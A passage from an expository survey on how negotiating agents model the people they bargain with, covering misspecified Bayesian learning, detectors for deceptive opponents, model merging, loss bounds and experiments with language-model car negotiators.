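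These results show that what the buyer learned works on more than one seller. They don't show how well it would negotiate with people, because the new sellers were also language models and may share habits that people lack, such as giving in to a persistent, well-worded argument. The software prevents the seller from going below cost, but above cost the seller could still concede more easily than a person would.

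In the example with the $50 budget, suppose simulated sellers eventually accept $35 nine times out of ten, while people accept it only half the time and otherwise walk away. Suppose both accept $40 in 95 percent of cases. In simulation, the buyer earns an average of 0.675 by insisting on $35 and 0.475 by offering $40, so training favours the lower price. With people, insisting on $35 would earn only 0.375, while offering $40 would still earn 0.475. Ficici and Pfeffer's best-response agents had the same problem when they met new players.

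A fixed simulated seller plays the same role in training as the wartime agent's fixed model of the player did in planning. Its assumptions about how people bargain are harder to inspect because they are spread through billions of learned parameters, whereas Pynadath and colleagues could list their model's assumptions about the player. If the trained buyer did badly with people, its designers would know that the simulated seller was inaccurate, but not which assumptions to change.

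## When none of the agent's models fits the person

An agent that keeps several models of the person, or learns one from data, can still meet someone none of its models fits. The favourable case, in which one of the models is exactly right, is a useful starting point for seeing how much a poor fit hurts the agent's performance.

### When one of the models is right

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a *principal* who pays a worker to do a task. Economists call the worker the agent, but "worker" avoids confusion with the negotiating agent. The worker plans optimally, like the modelled player in the wartime game, but has a wrong transition function. At each step, the principal promises payments that depend on what happens next. The worker then either declines or takes the action that looks best to him after subtracting his own costs.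 The principal knows how the world works and what each action costs the worker, but not what the worker believes.

Suppose a job takes effort that the worker values at 10 and has a lucky result one time in ten. A worker who knows the odds will do it for a flat payment of 10. A worker who thinks the lucky result comes one time in five would also accept a payment of 50 made only if the result is lucky. He expects to earn 10 on average but earns 5. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where principals promised more to workers with false beliefs than to workers with accurate ones but paid them less.

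To write such a contract, the principal has to find out what the worker believes. It starts with a finite list of candidate transition functions, all equally likely, and repeats four steps:

1. It draws one candidate at random, in proportion to the candidates' current probabilities.
2. It treats that candidate as the truth and works backwards from the last step to find the cheapest payments that would get the worker to take each action. It then picks the actions that are worth most to it.
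3. It offers these contracts and records what the worker does.
4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how likely each candidate made the worker's actions.

The principal can learn about the worker's beliefs only from his choices, because the results of the work follow the true odds whatever he thinks. The random draw in the first step makes the principal sometimes try a contract suited to a less likely candidate, and the worker's reply may be informative.

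Yılmaz and colleagues leave proving a guarantee for this method to future work. In their simulations, the principal had 300 candidates, including the right one, and 200 episodes in which to learn. With three contracts per episode, its beliefs converged on the right candidate. With only one contract per episode, the worker rarely or never reached some situations, and in some trials wrong candidates kept part of the probability because they fitted the record about as well as the right one.

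Bayes' rule does limit how badly the agent can predict. An agent that starts with M equally likely models gives any record of behaviour at least 1/M of the probability that the true model gives it. The ratio of the agent's probability to the true model's halves each time the agent's averaged prediction gives the person's actual choice half the probability that the true model does. With 300 models, that can happen only about eight times on balance, however long the negotiation lasts. This doesn't limit how much the agent can lose from those eight errors. It also doesn't help with offers the agent never makes, since the agent gets no replies to learn from.

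### What the agent learns when every model is wrong

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the assumption that the list of models includes the true one. He showed that, under certain conditions, beliefs still concentrate on a particular set of models, though the set may contain more than one model and beliefs need not settle within it. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list of models and independent observations, where beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for infinite collections of models.

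If p(x) is the true probability of an observation x and q(x) is the model's, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right and grows when the model gives a low probability to things that often happen. It is infinite if the model rules out something that does happen.

Suppose an agent has a record of 100 people answering the same offer. One of its models predicts that 20 percent of people accept and the other that 80 percent do, while the true figure is 55 percent. The divergence from the true figure is about 0.297 for the first model and 0.159 for the second, so the agent should come to favour the second. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by four, and each refusal divides them by four. With 55 acceptances and 45 refusals, the odds reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

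The agent started with even odds, so it predicted 50 percent, only 5 points from the truth. After 100 observations it is almost certain of a figure that is 25 points off. In about 3 percent of such samples, 45 people or fewer accept, and the agent becomes at least that sure of the 20 percent model, which is even further from the truth.

Whether the false belief lowers the agent's score depends on its alternatives. Suppose the offer is worth 60 points if accepted and nothing if rejected, and the agent could instead have a safe deal worth 40. If the agent put the chance of acceptance at 50 percent, it would take the safe deal. At 80 percent, it expects 48 points from the offer, so it makes the offer. If the person actually accepts 55 percent of the time, the agent averages 33 points, 7 fewer than the safe deal. If the safe deal were worth only 30, the false belief would do no harm, because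 making the offer would still be the better choice.

Bervoets and colleagues show that an agent can do better by updating its beliefs more cautiously than Bayes' rule. After each observation, it moves only part of the way from its old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives, and the steps get smaller as observations accumulate. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the agent's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its models. In the example, it would end with a probability of about 58 percent on the second model, and its prediction would be exactly 55 percent. But the agent learns more slowly this way when one of its models is right.

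The million-to-one odds only compare the two models with each other. To find out whether the better model fits the data, the agent has to compare its predictions with the record. If each person had an 80 percent chance of accepting, about 80 in 100 would accept, with a standard deviation of 4. The actual number, 55, is more than six standard deviations lower, so a simple check would expose the error.

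Yılmaz and colleagues also ran their simulation without the worker's true beliefs on the principal's list of candidates. They had the principal assume that workers choose with some randomness, which keeps Bayes' rule from eliminating every candidate. The closest candidate had an average divergence of 0.002 from the worker's beliefs, compared with 0.36 between those beliefs and the real world. The principal's beliefs nevertheless stayed spread over several candidates, and its contracts kept changing.

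Losses were smaller when the list had more candidates close to the worker's beliefs. But across the simulations, candidates that diverged from those beliefs by similar amounts could produce quite different results for the principal, and some distant candidates did about as well as closer ones. The measure of loss is also imperfect, because it counts any difference from the benchmark contract's value as a loss, even an improvement.

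### When the agent's offers change the evidence

In the example of the 100 replies, the offer never changed, but a negotiator chooses its next offer according to what it believes, and so affects what it observes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners in this position and note that their actions do not always converge.

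For example, an agent might have two models of the person, both wrong. It keeps 60 points if people accept its low offer and 40 if they accept its high one.

| | Low offer accepted | High offer accepted | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 80% | 90% | Low (48 points against 36) |
| Tough model | 20% | 60% | High (24 against 12) |
| Truth | 40% | 80% | High (32 against 24) |

When the agent trusts the lenient model, it makes low offers. The replies fit the tough model better, so it switches to high offers. The replies to high offers fit the lenient model better, so it eventually switches back. It keeps switching indefinitely, although the high offer is always the right one.

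The agent never models the person correctly, but it loses only a little over 1 point a round on average as a result. Replies to low offers shift its beliefs about six times as fast as replies to high ones, so it makes the low offer in only about one round in seven. Each low offer loses 8 points on average.

### An opponent who thinks one level deeper

So far, the person has behaved the same way whatever the agent believes. But a person who knows how the agent learns can choose her actions to mislead it. The far-sighted buyer did this when she refused a price of 70 to look like a buyer with a limit of 40.

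The interactive POMDP, which includes models of the other party in the state, can describe such opponents by level. A level −1 party doesn't model anyone and merely reacts. A level-0 party assumes it faces a level −1 party and plans its best response. A level-1 party assumes it faces a level-0 party, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite depth because exact solutions with unlimited nesting are not computable. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation further in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, although the number of possible policies remains a problem.

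A level-0 agent has no model of a level-1 opponent. Adding levels to the agent doesn't solve this, because the opponent may reason one level deeper. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates what an opponent can do with that extra level in a repeated ultimatum game.

A sender and a receiver play 12 rounds, and in each round the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. The level-0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start with offers near zero and raise them after refusals, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 of the money and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does well to refuse these two until their offers stop rising. It gains nothing by refusing the random sender, so it accepts whatever that sender offers.

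A level-1 sender knows this and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two threshold types would almost never make. Once the receiver is convinced that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence, so the receiver keeps believing that the sender is random. On average, the sender kept between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

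The deception works because the receiver uses Bayes' rule to compare only the types on its list. A random sender would be unlikely to produce a long run of low offers, but the receiver never checks whether the offers look random. Yılmaz and colleagues' worker similarly keeps his false beliefs even though his pay repeatedly falls short of what he expected.

### Noticing that no model fits

Alon and colleagues add a detector that compares each type with the record. They use the Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) for opponents outside the agent's models. After every round, the detector makes two checks on each type:

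- *Is this behaviour typical of the type?* If the type's actions are independent from round to round, the detector compares how often each action occurred with how often it should have. Otherwise it simulates many sequences of the type's actions and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails.
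- *Is the agent earning what it should?* The detector simulates the total reward the agent would have by now against this type. If the real total falls outside the central part of that range, the type fails.

A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. When every type has failed, the agent stops using its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, so that both sides get nothing.

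The level-1 sender knows how the detector works and plans around it. It still pretends to be random, but now has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly as much as it would from a random sender. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. Eventually the sender can no longer pass the checks profitably, and it lets the detector end the game. The sender that insists on keeping half takes part only when the checks are lenient.

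A lower ratio does not mean the receiver earned more. Against the less demanding sender, some settings left the receiver's reward about the same as without a detector, and others cut it by more than half. Alon and colleagues describe the overall result as fairer but possibly less lucrative. A designer who cares about the agent's earnings should judge the detector by the receiver's total reward.

The detector helps more clearly in the second game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two versions of the game, and only the row player may know which. The players choose at the same time in each of 12 rounds and learn their payoffs only after the last round. The table gives the row player's gain in each round.

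| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First game, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second game, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second game, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose they are playing the first game. A simple row player who expects the other side to choose at random plays top. A level-0 column player recognises the game from this and chooses middle, where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player therefore plays bottom, as if it were in the second game, and the column player chooses left and loses 4. But a level-2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses right, so the row player loses 2. The row player has no model of such an opponent, so it attributes the choice to random error and keeps bluffing.

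With the detector, the row player notices that a level-0 opponent would not behave like this and switches to top, the row with the better worst case. The column player's best response is then middle, and both get nothing, which saves the row player 2 points a round. A row player who always chose top in the first game would have been just as safe without any model of the opponent, but would have given up the chance to win 4 from a less sophisticated opponent. Alon and colleagues tested the detector in this game only for a level-1 player facing a level-2 opponent.

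### The cost of false alarms

A detector can also wrongly reject an opponent who is what she seems to be. In the ultimatum game, a random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver that wrongly refuses every offer loses an average of 0.5 per round. Alon and colleagues found that strict checks wrongly flagged random senders and cut the receiver's average reward. No setting was best against all the senders they tried.

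Their main illustrations use strict checks. The parameter ω determines which reward totals pass. Larger values are stricter in the published algorithm, although the text sometimes describes small values as strict. At ω = 0.3, only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles pass, so a random sender would fail a single check about 60 percent of the time, and the receiver repeats the check every round.

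Even a much lower rate of false alarms can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the detector leads deceptive senders to offer 0.3 a round instead of 0.2, but the receiver wrongly refuses every offer from one random sender in ten. If all senders are either deceptive or random, the detector raises the receiver's average earnings only when more than a third of them are deceptive.

The benefit comes from deterrence, since refusing a low offer earns less than accepting it. The simulated sender knows the detector in detail and gives up some of its profit to avoid setting it off. A person meeting the agent for the first time would discover the threat only when the agent carried it out, and both sides would lose the remaining deals. None of the experiments included people.

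With people, the larger problem is that the agent takes a poor fit as a sign of deception. The peer-reviewed version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent's beliefs go wrong only because of deception, never because its starting probabilities were poor or its list of types too short. People depart from an agent's models for many other reasons. A player in Powell28 who declined to attack did something that the wartime agent's only model ruled out. Her choice would have set off the alarm at once, although it benefited the agent. If the agent had then refused all further offers, it would have lost the generous ones that raised its share above 72 percent.

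The reward check would also have been triggered when the agent did unexpectedly well. Alon and colleagues suggest that a designer could limit the check to worse-than-expected results. They also propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how well each type fits, so that one odd action doesn't have to end the relationship.

Reasoning more deeply about the other side can also produce false suspicion. In simulations by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (*Between prudence and paranoia*), agents whose theory of mind was too sophisticated for the situation became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

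A poor fit could instead prompt the agent to look for a better model. The 2026 version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* mentions exploration as one possible response, and defensive action as an alternative when losses would be serious. In the example of the 100 replies, nobody was deceiving the agent, and it could correct its prediction by adding a model in which about half of people accept.

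## How accurate a model of the person needs to be

Adding models to an agent takes work, and a better prediction raises the agent's payoff only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the seller from the earlier price example can name only one price. Every buyer accepts 40, and some would also accept 70. Asking 70 is better only if more than 4/7 of buyers, or about 57 percent, would accept it.

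| Seller's estimate of the share | True share | Price it asks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 55% | 70 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 70 | 33 |

In the first row, the seller's estimate is 45 points too high, but the seller loses nothing because 40 is still the right price. In the second row, the estimate is only 5 points too high, but it leads the seller to choose the wrong price. Some of the wartime agent's errors were also harmless because they didn't change which action was best.

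### Merging models that lead to the same decision

Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, use this idea to shorten the list of models an agent keeps. A teacher who is planning a picnic might need to know which pupils prefer pizza to hamburgers, but she gains little from keeping track of their taste in music. The method goes through the candidate models one at a time and leaves out any that a model already on the list can replace. Pynadath and Marsella give three tests for this:

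- *Behaviour equivalence*: both models predict the same policy for the other party.
- *Utility equivalence*: the agent loses nothing by acting on the listed model when the new one is true, even if the two predict different behaviour.
- *Approximate utility equivalence*: the agent loses no more than a fixed tolerance.

Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests on a simulated school bully deciding whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looks on. The teacher can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. Her policy assigns one of these seven actions to each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker might do, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. The bully doesn't know how much she cares about each of the three pupils. If her concern for each pupil is a weight in steps of 0.1, and the three weights add up to 1, there are 66 possible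 teachers. Pynadath and Marsella also varied the bully's own goals in 66 ways.

The table shows how many of the 66 kinds of bully need a list of each length.

| Test for merging | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| No loss | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 10% | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 25% | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
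| Loss of up to 50% | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Behaviour equivalence alone shortens every list from 66 models to four or five. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only 8 of her 2,401 policies. Most of the others, such as punishing the bully only when he behaves, make no sense for her. A shorter list saves a lot of computation because the bully's policy has to specify an action for each model on it. With two actions, cutting the list from 66 models to five reduces the number of policies he has to consider from 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, to 32.

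Seven kinds of bully need only a single model if they accept a loss of up to 10 percent, which means they don't need to model the teacher at all. One kind still needs four models even if it accepts a loss of up to 25 percent. The number of models worth keeping therefore depends on the agent's goals as well as on the person it models.

The utility tests can fail when the agent keeps a distribution over models, because they compare two models at a time as if the agent were certain of one. Suppose the seller's list contains one buyer who never pays more than 40 and another who always accepts 40 and accepts 70 three times in ten. The best price for either is 40, so the test merges the second buyer into the first. Now suppose half of all buyers are of this second kind and half always accept 70. Asking 70 earns 45.5 on average, but a seller using the merged list calculates that it would earn only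 35, so it asks 40 and earns 5.5 points less per buyer.

With a tolerance above zero, the result can also depend on the order of the candidates. The seller loses 30 points if it mistakes a buyer with a limit of 70 for one with a limit of 40, and 40 points if it makes the opposite mistake. At a tolerance of 35 points, the result is one model if the low-limit buyer is first in the list and two if the high-limit buyer is first.

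Behaviour equivalence avoids both problems because models that predict the same actions are interchangeable in any mixture. However, the equivalence holds only for the game in which the designer tested it. For example, the troop-saver and the pessimist behave alike in Powell28 but differently once the player knows the odds.

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) applies behaviour equivalence to a graphical version of the interactive POMDP, in which an agent models a counterpart who is learning. In the paper's two-player tiger game, the other player may receive any of six observations after she acts, and each could leave her with different beliefs. One model of her can therefore become six after one step and as many as 216 after three. The method groups the updated models that predict the same behaviour and keeps one from each group.

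### A bound on the loss

Merging requires the designer to list the possible models. A more general approach is to bound how much the agent can lose if its predictions are accurate to within some margin. Suppose the agent knows the rules of the negotiation and is uncertain only about the person's behaviour. She acts H times, and the agent's total payoff lies between 0 and B. Suppose also that, in every situation, the model's probabilities for her actions are within e of the true ones in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of actions. If she can only accept or refuse, e is the largest possible error in the model's estimate of her chance of accepting.

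1. Choose any plan for the agent and imagine running it twice, once with the real person and once with the modelled one. It is possible to link the two runs so that, as long as they have matched so far, her next actions differ with probability at most e. The chance that the runs ever differ is then at most He.
2. If the runs match throughout, the agent's payoff is the same in both. If they don't, the payoffs differ by at most B. The model therefore misjudges the average payoff of any plan by at most BHe.
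3. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted payoff. At worst, the model overrates this plan by BHe and underrates the truly best plan by BHe, so the agent loses at most 2BHe.

A model with an error of 0.05 would be more accurate than almost any in this field. Even so, with a maximum payoff of 100 and five steps, its estimate of each plan's value can be off by 25 points, and the agent can lose up to 50.

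A finer calculation lowers the limit on the loss only a little. The standard version of the second step is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overestimates how errors build up because it counts further divergence between runs that have already diverged. In the example, the runs match for all five steps with probability at least 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The model can therefore misjudge each plan by at most 22.6 points, and the limit on the loss falls from 50 to about 45.

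The improvement is much larger for long interactions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and up to one point per step, the total payoff can't exceed 100. At the same error of 0.05, the old formula limits how far the model can misjudge a plan to 495 points, which is more than the maximum payoff, while Lobel and Parr's limits it to 83. They prove that this limit can't be lowered without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this as a sign that progress has to come from training models for a better objective.

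The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case. Suppose the agent can make either of two offers, each worth 100 points if the person accepts, and its model gives each a 50 percent chance of acceptance. If the true chances are 55 and 45 percent and the agent happens to choose the second, it loses 10 points on average, which is exactly 2BHe for one step. If the true chance is 55 percent for both, the model is just as inaccurate but the agent loses nothing.

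For many models of people, the bound is too large to be useful. The wartime agent predicted that players in Powell28 would always attack, and this prediction was off by 0.57. With 100 points of territory at stake, the bound for a single decision is 114 points, which is more than the total at stake.

By the same reasoning, if the agent's chosen plan beats every other plan by more than 2BHe according to the model, it is also the best plan for any person within e of the model. A seller that thinks 30 percent of buyers would pay 70 expects 40 points from the low price and 21 from the high one. The most it can earn is 70, so the low price is guaranteed to be better as long as the estimate is within about 14 percentage points of the true share. In fact, the estimate could be 27 percentage points too low before the high price became better. The condition is stricter than necessary here because it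 allows for errors in the predictions for both prices, while the seller is certain that everyone accepts 40.

Some analyses separate the sources of error. *CyberWorld* (2026), on automated defence against cyberattacks, adds an error term for the mechanics of the environment to one for strategy. In *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues consider an AI and a person who want the same outcome but disagree about how the world works. They bound the AI's loss when it wrongly assumes that she shares its view. They tighten the bound by measuring how far her response differs from the one the AI wanted and how much her actions affect what happens next. Even badly mistaken beliefs therefore do no harm if she acts as the AI wanted. They also prove that knowing her view never lowers the best result the AI can achieve when it commits to a policy and she responds to it.

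### What a richer model costs

That guarantee assumes the AI already has the right model of her and can compute its best policy. In practice, it has to learn about her from a few replies, and models that make similar predictions are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose one model predicts that she accepts an offer 20 percent of the time and another predicts 80 percent. If the second is right, about four replies are enough on average to raise its odds from even to 20 to 1. If the models instead predict 50 and 60 percent and the second is right, this takes about 150 replies on average, far more than a person will give in one negotiation.

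An agent with several models also needs a prior over them. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) compared ten ways of setting this prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. The agent had ten candidate policies for its opponent, always including the right one. It often identified the right policy within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. The choice of prior still affected its long-run payoff, even in games of 10,000 rounds, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves, which changed how the rest of the game was played.

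Looking further ahead sometimes allowed the agent to recover from a poor start, but in other cases it made the prior matter more. It also takes a lot of computation. Each round of these games has four possible outcomes, so an agent that looks ten rounds ahead must consider over a million sequences.

Designers can compute a prior from the losses each mistake would cause. Four of the methods that Albrecht and colleagues tested choose the probabilities that minimise the largest expected loss across the possible opponent types. For the seller with one price, this gives the low-limit buyer a probability of 4/7 and an expected loss of about 17 points against either buyer. The calculation assumes that the seller picks one type at random with these probabilities and treats it as the truth. A seller that weighs both types at once would ask 40 every time and lose 30 points whenever the buyer could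 pay 70. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, but found that such priors reliably improved the results they were designed to improve.

### A simple model that adapts quickly

When data are scarce, a simple model may be the better choice even if the designer knows it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that helps a person persist with a tedious task, such as physiotherapy. At each step, the AI can encourage the person to think about the long term, make the task less of a burden, or do nothing. It has to learn quickly what works for that person, before they give up.

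The *chainworld* model represents a person's progress as a position on a line between giving up and reaching her goal. She plans optimally, but may discount the future heavily or find exercise very unpleasant. The AI has to learn 11 numbers about her, including her discount factor and the burden of exercising.

Like Pynadath and Marsella, Nofshin and colleagues treat two models of a person as equivalent if they lead the AI to the same policy. The AI's best policy for any chainworld has up to three stages. The AI does nothing while the person is too far from her goal for help to work, helps when it can make a difference, and stops once she will continue without it. If the best policy for a more complicated person has the same three stages, she is equivalent to some chainworld, and the AI can model her as one without doing any worse.

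The experiments used 200 simulated people and 15 attempts at the task with each. When the people really were chainworlds, the AI that used the simple model was the first to match an AI that knew everything about them. A method that learned the value of each intervention by trial and error, without any model of the person, needed hundreds of attempts to do better than chance. A third method estimated every transition separately. In a large grid world, it had too many to estimate, so it still did no better than chance after 15 attempts.

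Nofshin and colleagues then made the people differ from the model in 12 ways, each at a low and a high level. The table shows four of these tests, with the AI's average reward on the sixth attempt. Values closer to zero are better, and "best alternative" is the best of five other methods.

| How the person differs from the model | Low level: simple model | Low level: best alternative | High level: simple model | High level: best alternative |
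|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much she values the goal fluctuates | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Her discount factor fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| She sometimes chooses a worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| The model misjudges her distance from the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

By these averages, the simple model did best in 10 of the 12 tests at the low level and 7 of the 12 at the high level, though Nofshin and colleagues count nine wins at the low level. It failed most clearly in the last row. The AI decides when to step in based on the person's distance from her goal, so an error in that distance leads it to help at the wrong time. The acceptance threshold has a similar role in a negotiation, and a designer with little data might do best to use it to estimate that threshold.

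These results come from simulated people, and the AI's objective was to help them succeed. Nofshin and colleagues left out anyone even the fully informed AI could not help, and tested only one kind of error at a time. They planned to check the model's assumptions with real users.

### Accurate beliefs without good offers

The loss bound assumes that the agent chooses the best plan under its model. If the model predicts that the agent's plan will score d points less than the best one, the bound becomes 2BHe + d. A more accurate model reduces only the 2BHe term.

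Language-model negotiators may have more trouble with the second part. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each side had a linear reward with randomly drawn weights. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a list of the other's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, with advice on how to exploit them. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

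The researchers measured the negotiators' beliefs by having a language model read their written reasoning and compare what they wrote about the other side with the truth. By the middle of the negotiation, informed negotiators' accuracy was above roughly 0.7. This mostly shows that they took in the information in their prompt, but uninformed negotiators also did better than chance.

The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is its ideal contract.

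| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer's result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so there is stronger evidence that the information failed to help the seller than that it did harm. The buyer's gain is also uncertain, because these averages may cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment. If so, counting each failed negotiation as zero would leave the buyer with about 0.56 whether or not the seller was informed, while the seller's result would be 0.31 with the information and 0.39 without it.

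The negotiators' offers show that sellers tended to go wrong by moving towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything they valued in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price for it.

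In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The negotiators chose their own opening prices, so the pattern doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one. An experiment that assigned opening prices at random could test whether it did.

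The researchers also had both sides write down a trade before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. With informed negotiators, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient. A buyer might offer a higher down payment for a better trade-in price, and the seller might then offer accessories in return for reversing the change in trade-in price. Each proposal was sensible on its own, but neither side was planning several moves ahead.

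A second model, DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results when only the seller was informed. The buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may use the information better. Both sides were also told that reaching a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none, which may have encouraged concessions.

### Choosing between one model and several

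A designer can estimate the value of a second model by solving the agent's planning problem with and without it, then comparing the average payoffs against the same mix of people. If a seller names one price and the two buyers are equally likely, the second buyer model adds nothing, because the seller asks 40 whether it considers both buyers or only the one with the low limit. Under Pynadath and Marsella's no-loss test, the designer would still keep both models, since mistaking one buyer for the other loses the seller 30 or 40 points.

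Considering both of the same two models earns the seller 8.5 points more on average when a short-sighted buyer returns for a second item. If replies can't distinguish between the models, as with Clifton's two motives, a well-chosen fixed model can do as well as a distribution over them.

A seller can earn more with a less accurate fixed model of the buyer. If 55 percent of buyers would pay 70, the high-limit model is right more often than the low-limit one. But a seller that uses the high-limit model asks 70 and averages 38.5, while one that uses the low-limit model averages 40. Pynadath and colleagues judge an improvement to a model by whether the interaction goes better, and the same standard therefore applies to choosing the initial model.

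Before collecting more data about people, a designer can also calculate the most that better predictions could add. At even odds, a seller that knew every buyer's limit would average 55 instead of 40, so no model of the buyer can add more than 15 points a sale. For a language-model negotiator, the designer can run this test by putting the other side's true preferences in the prompt. In the car negotiations, this raised the result for informed buyers by 0.016 and lowered it for informed sellers by 0.044, so a more accurate model of the other side would probably not have helped either much until they became better at using it.
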